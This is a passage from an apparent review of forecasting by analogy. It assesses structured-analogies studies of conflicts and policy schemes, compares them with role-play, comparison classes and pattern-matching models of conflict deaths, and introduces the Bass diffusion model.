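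In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tried again with larger samples. In two studies with 322 people, thinking about whether past projects finished later than expected had no effect on forecasts. Four more studies with 1,425 people used a more structured procedure. Participants listed several similar projects and recorded how early or late each had finished compared with their original forecast. Some also saw the average and were told to use it. Forecasts became less optimistic in three of the four studies, and the versions that compared past projects with the original forecasts cut the bias by about half a day.

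But Friesdorf found only weak and inconsistent links between the times people recalled and the forecasts they made. The procedure may have just prompted everyone to add some time. In the last study, the correlation between forecast and actual finishing times was between 0.33 and 0.50 in five of the six groups. It was only 0.09 in the group that went through every step, so that group's forecasts barely predicted who would finish early. This may be luck, since each group had only about 45 people, but it is another case where reducing bias did not improve individual forecasts.

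These experiments bear only indirectly on conflicts. People are optimistic about their own work, so a procedure that makes them more cautious will improve their forecasts on average even if they learn nothing from the cases. An expert predicting whether a dispute will end in a strike or a settlement has no such bias to correct. The finding that people can describe their past accurately and then ignore it does apply to conflicts, so remembering cases is not enough. The fixed rule in structured analogies guards against forecasters ignoring the cases they recall.

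### Or is recall a sign of a better forecaster?

An expert who thinks of three similar disputes may simply understand disputes better. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) give some support to this idea, finding that expert geoscientists spontaneously produced analogies based on the right causal principle when the example came from geoscience. Non-scientists and scientists from other fields produced more of these analogies when prompted to look for causes. When the principle came from outside geoscience, everyone needed prompting, including the geoscientists. Recalling good analogies therefore seems to be a mark of expertise within a field. This might explain why years spent managing conflicts in general were such a poor guide to accuracy on these eight.

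Experts might also decide how a conflict will end and then remember cases that ended that way. Those with good instincts would then list good analogues, even if the analogues contributed nothing to the forecast. In one of Friesdorf's studies, students who had already made their final forecast recalled finishing past projects about a day earlier than expected, while students who recalled past projects before making any forecast remembered finishing slightly late. Making the forecast may have changed what they remembered. Alternatively, students who knew that the exercise was meant to improve their accuracy may have felt they ought to report later times.

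Differences between conflicts can't have produced the gap between 38% and 56%, because Green and Armstrong compared experts with one analogue and experts with several on the same conflict before averaging the results. Otherwise, the gap might have arisen because conflicts that bring analogues to mind more readily are also easier to forecast.

The number of comparisons matters more. Green and Armstrong sorted the forecasts in six ways. If none of the six made a difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one P value of 0.02 or lower would still be about 11%. They also formed the 60% group by combining the two conditions that had done well on the same eight conflicts, so its accuracy on new conflicts would probably be lower.

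To test whether recalling more analogues makes forecasts more accurate, researchers could randomly assign experts to give either one analogue or as many as they can remember. They would then compare the two groups' accuracy, regardless of how many analogues each expert actually gave. The second group should do better if recall improves accuracy, but not if recall is only a sign of knowledge.

The number of analogues is known before the outcome, so an administrator can use it in either case. Green and Armstrong suggest judging experts by whether they supply analogues, how many they supply, and whether they have direct experience of them, but this discards most of the answers. Of the 141 responses from people asked to use structured analogies, 44 contained two or more analogues, and only 23 of those came from people with direct experience of the closest analogue. At that rate, an administrator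 who wanted five such forecasts for one conflict would need about 30 completed questionnaires.

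## Has the result held up in later tests?

Later tests have mostly found that forecasts based on analogues are slightly more accurate than unaided judgment, but some of these gains disappear on closer inspection. Groups that met to share their analogues made much more accurate forecasts, though researchers have scored only about 15 such groups, on four targets.

None of these tests repeated the original experiment on conflicts. Most asked people to forecast the results of government programmes or large projects. Nearly all used semi-structured analogies, the version without the fixed rule.

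### Two government technology schemes

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two schemes run by an EU government. One paid undergraduates up to €400 towards a laptop. The other offered parents of high school pupils free training in internet safety, a certificate and two months of broadband.

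Twenty experts forecast unaided and 20 used semi-structured analogies. Ten used the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's forecasts and then revise their own. The last five formed an interaction group, which shared analogues and agreed on one forecast during a three-hour meeting in a restaurant with an experienced facilitator. They spent the first hour on introductions and a light dinner.

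The table shows the average error as a percentage of the outcome.

| Question | Outcome | Unaided | Semi-structured analogies | Delphi | Interaction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students who bought a laptop | 87.0% | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half the students had joined | 3.5 | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
| Share of parents trained | 52.2% | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
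| Share of parents certified | 31.3% | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Share of parents who took the broadband | 15.0% | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
| Mean | | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

Semi-structured analogies reduced the mean error by 8.4%, but this gain depends on one question, which asked for a number of weeks. Unaided experts missed by an average of 7.5 weeks and those using analogies by 5.1. The actual outcome was only 3.5 weeks, so the percentage errors were 214% and 146%, large enough to dominate the mean. Without that question, experts using analogies did worse than unaided experts, with a mean error of about 72% compared with 65%.

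Leaving out the broadband question instead would make analogues look excellent, at 61% compared with 82%. Five questions are too few when removing one can reverse the result or triple the gain. Nikolopoulos and colleagues repeated their main comparisons ten times, dropping a random 10% of the sample each time, and the same methods stayed ahead. That shows the results don't depend on a few experts, but they could still depend on one question.

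The experts' level of experience matters too. Nikolopoulos and colleagues divided them into high and low expertise, using their self-rated skill in policy forecasting and their years in the technology market and in making policy for it. Converting the errors they report for each group into percentages gives this comparison:

| Expertise | Unaided | Semi-structured analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 125% (11 experts) | 86% (12 experts) |
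| High | 59% (9 experts) | 89% (8 experts) |

Analogues improved the forecasts of less expert participants but worsened those of more expert ones. Even on the question about weeks, the high-expertise group was off by 1.9 weeks unaided and by 5.1 weeks using analogues. Nikolopoulos and colleagues list greater expertise among the conditions under which structured analogies beat unaided judgment. These figures suggest the opposite, but with eight or nine people in a group, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

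The Delphi experts' first forecasts are also direct evidence that the groups differed in ability. The experts made these forecasts without any method, just as the unaided group did, but their mean error was 76%, compared with 95% for the unaided group. This 19-point gap is more than twice the 8-point gain from analogues.

A larger comparison includes everyone who forecast alone, including the interaction group's members before they talked. The 30 people without a method had a mean error of about 89%, and the 25 using analogues had a mean error of about 82%. Excluding the question about weeks, the figures are 65% and 68%. These results suggest that analogues made little or no difference here to people working alone.

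One reason may be that these experts had few analogues. They recalled an average of about 0.8 per scheme, and some recalled none. Unlike Green and Armstrong, Nikolopoulos and colleagues kept the experts who recalled none in the analogies group, which reduces any measured benefit from the analogues.

Analogues didn't make the experts more realistic about their uncertainty either. Each expert gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% of the time for those using analogues.

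### A disguised space mission

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tested MBA students on one real project in early 2018. The students read a disguised description of a mission to send a European-built probe to another planet, then forecast what share of its five scientific objectives the mission would achieve. They chose from five bands of 20 percentage points, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The correct answer was 80%.

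Unaided forecasts were right 22.64% of the time, semi-structured analogies 27.27% and interaction groups 57.14%. (Everyone correctly answered two further questions, on whether the mission would find water and take close-up pictures, so those can't separate the methods.)

The paper gives the sample sizes as 53 students, 45 students and eight groups. But no whole number of correct answers out of 45 gives 27.27%, and none out of eight gives 57.14%. The percentages fit 12 of 53, 12 of 44 and 4 of 7. If those are the real counts, 12 students were right with each method, and the percentage rose only because nine fewer students gave a forecast the second time.

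Litsiou and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy from 22.64% to 27.27% as an improvement of about 20%. The error rate fell by 6%. If all 44 students had picked a band at random, there would have been about a 15% chance that at least 12 (27.27%) would be right, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The groups' result is harder to attribute to guessing, since at least four of seven groups would be right by chance only about 3% of the time. But the same students used all three methods. They forecast unaided in five minutes, spent 15 minutes on analogues two days later, and met in groups of six or seven a week after they started. By then they had already thought about the mission twice. They also had much more time and internet-connected laptops. The description included the mission's budget, objectives and the number of companies involved, so a group could have identified the mission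 and looked up what happened.

Everyone also forecast the outcome of the same mission, which met 80% of its objectives. Anything that made groups more optimistic than individuals would therefore have raised the groups' score, though it would have lowered it if the mission had failed.

### Other tests on projects and policies

The most consistent result in favour of analogues comes from a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the success of megaprojects with Judgmental Methods* (Litsiou, 2021). Litsiou asked 50 master's students in project management six questions about a disguised recreational facility in the centre of a large city. Two were about budget and duration overruns, and one was about how far the project would deliver its social and economic benefits. The other three were yes/no questions from the points of view of the project manager, the funders and the public.

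| Question | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi (5 groups) | Interaction groups (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overrun question, average error | 20.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 12.2 |
| Second overrun question, average error | 56.4 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 39.8 |
| Benefits, average error | 32.8 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Project manager's view, correct | 64% | 72% | 100% | 60% |
| Funders' view, correct | 54% | 66% | 60% | 100% |
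| Public's view, correct | 90% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Forecasts made with analogues were more accurate than unaided ones on all six questions, though only slightly on the first. As before, every student forecast first without analogues and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. A control group that forecast twice without analogues would have shown how much. The six questions also all concern one project, so they are not independent tests.

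Forty-five of the 50 students used semi-structured analogies. Litsiou classes the other five as having used the full method, and they answered all three yes/no questions correctly. That fits the earlier finding that a fixed rule beats the expert's own forecast, but five students is a very small sample. In a separate sample of 13 undergraduates, average error with analogues more than doubled on one overrun question and fell by about two-thirds on the other.

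An earlier thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (Savio, 2010), describes five experiments. The last three concerned schemes that paid people to scrap old, polluting cars. Participants forecast, for example, how many of four million eligible vehicles owners would hand in during the first seven months. In the third experiment, undergraduates complained that recalling analogues and putting figures on their outcomes was too difficult. Savio then redesigned the questionnaire so that people matched each analogue to one of several ranges, much as Green and Armstrong's experts had matched theirs to a list of options.

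Savio concludes that analogues were more accurate than unaided judgment, that giving people more support improved accuracy further, and that the experts forecast about as well as governments did. But only one experiment used experts, and it had just ten, five for each method, recruited by contacting more than 90 people. In *A strategic forecasting framework for governmental decision-making and planning*, Savio and Nikolopoulos (2013) later recommended structured analogies as a tool for government officials.

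A forecast can beat unaided judgment and still be too inaccurate to act on. Litsa, Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos (2012), in *Forecasting the Success of Governmental "Incentivized" Initiatives*, tested forecasts about a subsidy for replacing old air conditioners. They call structured analogies useful but report that every method was "considerably off the mark". Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, applied both methods to the economy but did not set out to measure their accuracy, so their work is not evidence of how accurate the methods are.

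These studies also weaken the most promising finding from the original experiment, that experts with two or more analogues forecast much better than those with one. In the laptop and internet-safety test, people with two or three analogues seemed more accurate. But Savio found no sign that the number mattered, even though the five experts who used analogues recalled between three and eight each. Litsiou found no benefit either, and students with more than one analogue did worse than the full group on four of the six questions.

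### Does training people to use analogues help?

The test closest to the original in subject matter was a nine-month geopolitical forecasting tournament in 2016 and 2017, described in *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020). It had 14 questions, such as whether the United States would ask to leave the UN climate convention by a given date. Participants gave probabilities and could update them. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast of an event that occurs scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

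Katsagounos and colleagues randomly divided 314 people into two groups. Both groups received 40 minutes of training in biases, statistics and updating beliefs in response to new evidence. One group also received 12 minutes of training on breaking a forecast into parts and 8 minutes on structured analogies.

The extra training made little difference to the number of outstanding forecasters. Each group produced one "superforecaster", someone in the top 2% on nearly every question. Among people who completed the tournament, 22 of the 109 with extra training (20%) were consistently in the top quarter, compared with 14 of the 86 without it (16%). The difference is not significant. The average standardised score was slightly better with the extra training (−0.12 compared with 0.14, where zero is average and lower is better).

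The random assignment should make this stronger evidence than the other tests, but many people dropped out. Katsagounos and colleagues describe the groups as equal in size at the start, which would mean that about 69% of those with extra training finished, compared with 55% of the rest. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two sets of finishers may have differed in motivation as well as training.

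Even a clear gain would be weak evidence about analogues, because the lesson on them took eight minutes out of an hour and was paired with a longer lesson on something else. As Katsagounos and colleagues acknowledge, training people in a method doesn't guarantee that they use it.

### Why did discussion help here but not in the original study?

In the eight conflicts, experts who talked to colleagues were no more accurate than those who worked alone. In the technology test, however, the interaction group's mean error was less than half that of the unaided experts. Much of that advantage existed before the group met. The researchers had deliberately chosen five people with high expertise, whose mean error was about 64% when they forecast alone with analogues. So about 31 of the 52 percentage points separating the group from the unaided experts came from the choice of members or from the analogues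 they used on their own, which leaves 21 points for the meeting.

Averaging probably accounts for some of the 21-point difference. The 64% is the average of five people's errors, while the group's 43% is the error of a single shared forecast. Suppose half of all parents sign up for a course, and two experts had forecast 40% and 60%. Each is wrong by ten points, but their average, 50%, is exactly right. When some forecasts are too high and others too low, combining them reduces the error, whether or not the forecasters talk. A fair test of discussion would compare the group's forecast with the average of its members' earlier forecasts. The figures for unaided judgment, semi-structured analogies and Delphi are also averages of individual errors, so the interaction group has the same advantage over them.

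Averaging couldn't provide this benefit in the conflicts study because the experts chose between outcomes that have no midpoint, such as a strike and a settlement.

The discussions were also very different. Green and Armstrong let experts decide whom to consult, so the colleagues they chose might have known nothing about similar disputes. The fixed rule also meant that hearing about another case could change the forecast only if that case ranked first or broke a tie.

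In the technology test, by contrast, every group member was an expert who had already listed some analogues, and the facilitator had them repeat the exercise aloud. The group produced three analogues for the laptop scheme and four for the parents' scheme, while the experts working alone had averaged fewer than one. Nikolopoulos and colleagues attribute the higher numbers to this pooling and to the members' varied backgrounds. They also suggest that people try harder when others can see what they contribute.

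The Delphi result fits the idea that pooling analogues improves accuracy. The Delphi experts saw the average, highest and lowest forecasts, with brief reasons for the extremes, but did not exchange analogues. Their mean error fell from 76% to 69% between rounds, a smaller improvement than the interaction group's. But the figure for each round is an average of individual experts' errors, so it doesn't include the benefit of combining their forecasts.

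None of these studies included a group that met and talked without using analogues. Nikolopoulos and colleagues suggest this as a future experiment, and it would be the most informative one, since it would show whether the groups did well because of the analogues or the meeting. The interaction groups in the student tests had the same advantages of selection by order, extra time or averaging, so they don't answer this question either.

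### The claim of a 40% error reduction

According to Litsiou and colleagues, Armstrong and Green's 2018 review, *Forecasting methods and principles*, found that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40% across ten comparisons from three studies, a much larger gain than any of those above.

That is hard to reconcile with the 21% reduction for the method as a whole in the original study. Averaging the reductions for the individual conflicts gives only 16%, because the method did so badly on the nurses' dispute. If the ten comparisons counted each of the eight conflicts separately, with equal weight, even two perfect results from the other studies would raise the average to only 33%.

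The 40% must therefore come from a different set of comparisons or a more favourable version of the method. The best-qualified experts in the original study, who had several analogues and direct experience of the closest one, achieved a similar reduction of 41%. The interaction group in the technology test reduced error by 54%. So 40% may fairly describe what analogues have achieved under good conditions, but an organisation that sends the questionnaire to whichever experts it can find should expect much less.

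### Independent tests and language models

A different team from the original ran these later tests, which adds some support, but the tests are not independent of one another. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos is an author of every published study described above and supervised Savio's thesis. If that team's way of recruiting people or writing questions favoured analogues, the same bias could affect most of the results. Researchers outside both teams could provide a stronger replication by randomly assigning experts to methods, using the full procedure with its fixed rule, and testing it on many new conflicts.

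None of these studies used a language model to supply the analogues, so they don't show how accurate that approach is. A model could make analogues easier to find, since the experts on the two technology schemes often couldn't think of a single similar case, and a model can list dozens. A useful test would have to check that the cases were real and their outcomes correctly described. It would also have to use situations whose outcomes were unknown when the model's training ended, and compare the forecasts with those the same model makes without analogues.

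## How do analogies compare with other methods of forecasting conflict?

On the same eight conflicts, structured analogies were less accurate than role-play but more accurate than game theorists' forecasts. Researchers have also tested whether past cases help in forecasting tournaments, which score the probabilities people give to events, and in models that forecast deaths in armed conflict. Those tests can show whether similar cases improve these forecasts, but not whether they help predict a decision.

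### Game theorists and role-players

In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict and act out their dealings with each other. The decision they reach is the forecast. Green used university students as role-players. Other students, and 23 experts in game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do), read about the conflicts and picked the most likely outcome. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for each of these three groups and for structured analogies.

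| Conflict | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | 5% | 6% | 27% | 29% |
| 55% Pay Plan | 13% | 29% | 57% | 60% |
| Distribution Channel | 15% | 23% | 50% | 75% |
| Telco Takeover | 29% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Zenith Investment | 35% | 22% | 38% | 59% |
| Personal Grievance | 35% | 43% | 36% | 60% |
| Water Dispute | 51% | 75% | 92% | 90% |
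| Nurses Dispute | 64% | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Average | 31% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

The game theorists did no better than the students, and barely better than chance (28%). People expect game theorists to do better than that. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflict, including academics, managers and police educators, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for unaided novices.

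Game theorists had done better in an earlier experiment. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, reported that they were right 37% of the time on six conflicts, compared with 28% for unaided judgment and 64% for role-play. But Armstrong's commentary, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that biases in the design favoured game theory and that its advantage over unaided judgment might be illusory. Armstrong left out one case, a decision about a drug, because its description involved no interaction between parties. On the other five, game theorists scored 28% and unaided students 27%.

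These results reflect the accuracy of game theorists more than that of game theory, because Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model of a conflict. Green suggests a study that requires them to build one. Game theorists with at least five years in the field were right 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the rest.

Structured analogies were more accurate than game theorists on seven of the eight conflicts, but less accurate than simulated interaction, a form of role-play, on seven. Role-play was more accurate than analogies by an average of 16 percentage points, which reduced error by about 30%. The two methods were within three points of each other on three conflicts, and role-play led by more than 20 points on the other five. The permutation test used earlier gives a one-tailed P value of about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain role-play's lead on these eight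 conflicts.

Role-play also gives a better answer when a forecaster runs it several times. More than half of the simulations produced the right outcome on six of the eight conflicts, compared with three for structured analogies. The most common simulation result was right on seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right on three.

Experts who had several analogues and direct experience of the closest one were accurate 60% of the time, close to the role-players' 62%. However, these experts were a small subgroup, while the role-players' figure covers all 105 simulations.

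Participants were not randomly assigned to the methods, so differences in accuracy may partly reflect differences between the groups. This probably put role-play at a disadvantage, because the role-players were students and the people using analogies were experts.

### What might role-play capture that analogues miss?

The Telco Takeover case may show why simulations can predict outcomes that analogies miss. Alltel ended up buying the mobile business it had already refused. Four of the ten simulations reached this outcome, but only one of the 19 forecasts from game theorists and users of structured analogies did. Two groups who have to keep negotiating after a rejected bid may return to an offer that one of them turned down earlier. An analogy gives the result of a different takeover, which may not have included such an offer. This explanation is only plausible, since 29% of the unaided students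 also picked the right outcome without role-playing.

Armstrong's explanation is that forecasts improve as the method represents the situation more realistically, which Green set out to test. People judging a conflict from outside tend to neglect how each side's decisions depend on the other's. Role-players can't ignore this because another person is reacting to what they do.

Playing a role may also change how people see the facts. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995), who gave all participants the same material about a legal dispute but told half that they would represent the complainant and half that they would represent the defendant. The two groups gave different estimates of a fair judgment. If the real parties have the same bias, a role-player who acquires it will predict their behavior better than a neutral expert.

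When the New Zealand government split up the state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy role-played the managers of the competing firms to see how the new market would behave. The result differed so much from what they believed would happen that they ignored it. A general manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is a single anecdote told afterwards, and the manager would have had no reason to remember the role-play if it had been wrong.

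The simulations may have been accurate partly because students in a classroom exercise like to reach agreement, and several of these conflicts ended in agreement. This could explain the high scores on the Nurses Dispute and the Water Dispute, but not the 55% Pay Plan, where 60% of the simulations correctly predicted that the football players would strike for most of the season.

Role-play takes more people than structured analogies. According to Green's thesis, 492 participants produced the 105 simulated forecasts, nearly five per forecast, while an expert can fill in a structured-analogies questionnaire alone. Role-play also needs a small number of identifiable parties with a decision to make. Forecasters can find analogues for a wider range of questions, including how many people will die in a civil war next year, which role-players couldn't act out in a single meeting.

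### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

A forecaster in a geopolitical tournament can start with a comparison class, a set of similar past events. If three of 20 similar leaders lost power within a year, the forecaster would start with a 15% chance that the current leader will too. This method applies Kahneman's outside view to politics. It uses the frequency of an outcome across the set, while structured analogies use the outcome of the closest case.

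The main evidence comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested a training module that took less than an hour and taught a list of principles, starting with comparison classes. Forecasters who received the training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, this is good evidence that the module as a whole caused the improvement. The study doesn't show which principle was responsible, and Chang and colleagues say future work should separate their effects.

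Some forecasters also labelled their forecasts with the principles they had used, and those labelled "comparison classes" were the most accurate. This correlation does not show that comparison classes improved accuracy, because forecasters chose when to use them and the questions that suit them may be easier. For example, a forecaster asked whether a secure, long-serving president will fall within three months might look at the record of similar presidents and give a probability of about 5%. If the president stays in power, that forecast scores 0.0025, which is almost perfect. A close election with no useful precedent might get a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 whoever wins. Forecasts that used comparison classes would then score better even if the comparison classes added nothing to what forecasters already knew.

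Karvetski and colleagues (2022) used automated text analysis to study forecasters' written reasons for their predictions in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* They found that the best forecasters mentioned more comparison classes and wrote more about the past. These forecasters also weighed conflicting arguments more, so their accuracy could have come from that or from knowing more about politics. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made other forecasters' written reasons more like those of the best. This is consistent with comparison classes improving accuracy, but training and teamwork changed several habits at once.

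A direct test would give a randomly chosen group of forecasters one instruction, to find a comparison class, and have all forecasters answer the same questions. The tournament described earlier came closer to this, but it taught structured analogies together with another lesson.

### Matching patterns in death counts

A computer can also find analogues by searching every country's records for periods when monthly deaths in armed conflict rose and fell much as they recently have in the country of interest. It then uses what happened next as the forecast. *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* (Chadefaux, 2022) introduced a version of this method and reported lower errors than the benchmark in a forecasting competition. That version's forecasts were mostly flat because it averaged over all past sequences, giving more weight to similar ones.

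Schincariol, Frank and Chadefaux published an improved version, the Shape finder, in 2025. Schincariol's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Instability* (2026), reprints the paper. The method works as follows:

1. Take a country's deaths in state-based conflict (fighting in which at least one side is a government) over the last ten months.
2. Compare them with every stretch of eight to 12 months in the historical record, which starts in 1989. The comparison rescales each stretch, so that only its shape matters and not the number of deaths.
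3. Allow for differences in speed by stretching or compressing time, a technique called dynamic time warping. The series 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 3, 1 then count as similar, because both go up and come down.
4. Keep the closest matches, relaxing the standard if there are fewer than five.
5. Collect the 12 months that followed each match, group the ones that look alike, and average the largest group to get the forecast.

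This method resembles structured analogies without the expert. The search covers every recorded case instead of ending at a convenient one, and a fixed rule produces the forecast. But cases are matched only on the pattern of deaths, not on why people were fighting. In the thesis's example, deaths in the wars in Congo and Bosnia rose, paused and then escalated sharply, although the wars' causes had little in common. In Gentner's terms, such a match is closer to surface similarity than to relational similarity.

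The researchers tested the method by forecasting 2022 and 2023 from earlier data. They compared it with predicting no deaths anywhere, with repeating the recent past, and with VIEWS, an early-warning system that combines many models and sometimes hundreds of variables, such as economic conditions and political institutions.

Predicting no deaths is hard to beat on the usual score, mean squared error. Most countries have no conflict deaths in most months, and a forecast that gets the timing of violence slightly wrong can score worse than one that predicts no violence at all. Suppose 100 people die in March. A forecast of zero for every month has one error of 100, which is 10,000 when squared. A forecast of 100 deaths in April and none in March has two such errors, so its total is twice as large, even though it predicted the right number of deaths and was only a month off. By this measure,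 VIEWS was not significantly better than predicting zero everywhere.

The Shape finder had a somewhat higher squared error than VIEWS but was better at anticipating rises and falls. The researchers measured this with their own score, which gives most credit for predicting large changes and half credit for being a month early or late. The score may favour the Shape finder because the two were designed together, though a different measure of how well the shapes matched gave similar results. A combination of the two systems, which took about two-thirds of its forecasts from the Shape finder, beat each system and both simple benchmarks on squared error and on the new score.

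They also ran a check that the studies of human experts lack. When they replaced the matched cases with randomly chosen ones, the forecasts got clearly worse, especially on squared error. So the similarity of the cases contributed something, and the gain didn't come merely from consulting history. (Using only the few closest matches also did worse than grouping many.)

The method did best in countries with heavy and fluctuating violence, such as Afghanistan and Colombia, and badly where one month of deaths interrupted a peaceful period, as in Spain or Papua New Guinea. Because it ignores scale, it can match a few deaths in a peaceful country with the start of a large war. It also always forecasts zero deaths after ten months without any, so it can never predict a new conflict. The VIEWS model uses many more variables but has not reliably predicted new conflicts either.

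### Smaller areas and live forecasts

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) extends the method to maps of Africa and the Middle East, divided into squares about 55 km across. The extended method matches how violence spread across neighbouring squares as well as how it changed over time. The study also tested the assumption behind all forecasting by analogy, that similar cases turn out similarly. The more alike two past patterns were, the more alike their outcomes tended to be, both in where and when deaths occurred and in whether violence grew or declined.

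Over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, the map version of the pattern-matching method had lower squared error than VIEWS in over 62% of about 6,000 comparisons, though many of the differences were tiny. It did much better on total deaths across whole conflict zones. On the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, for example, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and the map version predicted that many in eight squares. Seven squares actually had more than seven deaths. Most of the improvement came from cases like this, where VIEWS predicted too many deaths. Both systems predicted too few deaths when violence suddenly more than tripled, which is when a warning would be most useful.

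The comparison is somewhat unfair to VIEWS. Its developers tuned it for forecasts up to 36 months ahead and made the forecasts in this comparison in real time, while Schincariol designed a method for a six-month horizon and applied it to events that had already happened. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports beating VIEWS with a different kind of model, so this result is not unique to analogies.

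Live forecasts are a stricter test, and Schincariol reports that a monthly public version of the Shape finder has performed well. Results from the VIEWS prediction challenge, which compared many methods on the same future months, are less encouraging. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from 13 teams that forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. Two teams used dynamic time warping, one for countries and one for map squares.

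Teams in the challenge had to give a range of possible death counts with their probabilities, instead of a single number. A 1% chance of 100 deaths has the same average as one certain death, but a government would prepare for them very differently. The challenge therefore also tests something not covered by the published Shape finder results, which were based on single-number forecasts.

In February 2025, with several months of the challenge left, the organisers' benchmark, Conflictology, was leading for both countries and map squares, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge. Conflictology uses a place's recent death counts as the range of what could happen next. Neither of the teams using dynamic time warping was among the runners-up that PRIO named. Similarly, most models in an earlier VIEWS competition scored worse than a forecast of no change.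 For a war already under way, forecasts based on its own last few months compete strongly with forecasts based on other wars.

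## How are earlier products used to forecast the spread of a new one?

Forecasters usually fit an equation to an earlier product's sales history and assume that the new product will spread at a similar rate. They need an earlier product because a new one has no sales to extrapolate before launch.

Firms can rarely wait for sales data before forecasting a new product's spread, because by the time they have enough to estimate the curve well, they have already made their critical investment decisions (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007, *The Bass Model*). According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, stable estimates need data from both the takeoff and the slowdown, which are the two events a firm most wants to predict.

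Unaided judgment is a doubtful substitute for analogy. Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, recounts that when mobile phones were new, T-Mobile expected to sell them only to business people who were short of time and did not foresee millions of teenage customers with time to spare. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, knew of no research on how well managers can draw a new product's whole sales curve. They expected poor results, because people forecast exponential growth badly even when they can see the earlier data.

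### The Bass model

The usual equation comes from the marketing researcher Frank Bass. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on eleven products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. It counts adoptions, meaning first purchases, so a family's second television doesn't count. The rate of adoption at any moment is

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

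Here Y is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the number who eventually will, so m − Y is the number still to adopt.

The first term covers people who adopt independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which the remaining buyers do this. The second term covers people who adopt because others have. It depends on the coefficient of imitation, q, and on Y/m, the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. Imitation includes word of mouth and cases where a product becomes more useful as it spreads, as telephones did.

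Suppose 10 million people will eventually buy a product, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.45. At launch there is nobody to imitate, and 200,000 people adopt per year. Once 2 million have adopted, the first term has fallen to 160,000 a year because fewer potential buyers remain, but imitation adds 720,000. At 8 million, the first term is only 40,000, while imitation again adds 720,000 because there are four times as many owners to copy but only a quarter as many people left to copy them.

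Adoption therefore peaks somewhere in between. Writing F for Y/m and dividing the equation by m gives

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

This is largest when F = (q − p)/2q, which is just under half the market when p is small. The time it takes to get there is

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

The formula applies when q is larger than p. Otherwise adoption is fastest at launch and slows afterward, as it does for blockbuster films.

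With p = 0.02 and q = 0.45, the peak comes after 6.6 years. If a forecaster borrowed that q from an earlier product but the new product's true q were 0.71, the peak would actually come after 4.9 years. An error of this size is realistic, since Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, found that one of their methods underestimated q by an average of 0.26.

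| Years after launch | Share of eventual buyers, forecast (q = 0.45) | Share of eventual buyers, actual (q = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 29% | 51% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

The firm could hardly detect the error from first-year sales, since the two curves are less than half a percentage point apart at that stage. By the fifth year, the product has nearly 80% more owners than forecast. A factory built to supply the forecast peak of 1.2 million buyers a year would need to supply 1.9 million.

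The date of the peak doesn't depend on m, which drops out when we divide the equation through by m. The height of the peak is m(p + q)²/4q, so it is proportional to m. If the market turned out to be 20 million people instead of 10 million, twice as many would adopt each year, but the peak would still come after 6.6 years.

Products don't always follow the Bass model's smooth curve. In their review, Goodwin and colleagues cite research showing that really new consumer durables take an average of ten years to take off. Bass suggested not applying the model until adoptions reach 1–3% of their peak level, so a forecaster may also need to predict when that will happen. Sales of other products grow quickly, slump for several years and then recover, a pattern the model cannot reproduce.

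### Why forecasters borrow p and q but not m

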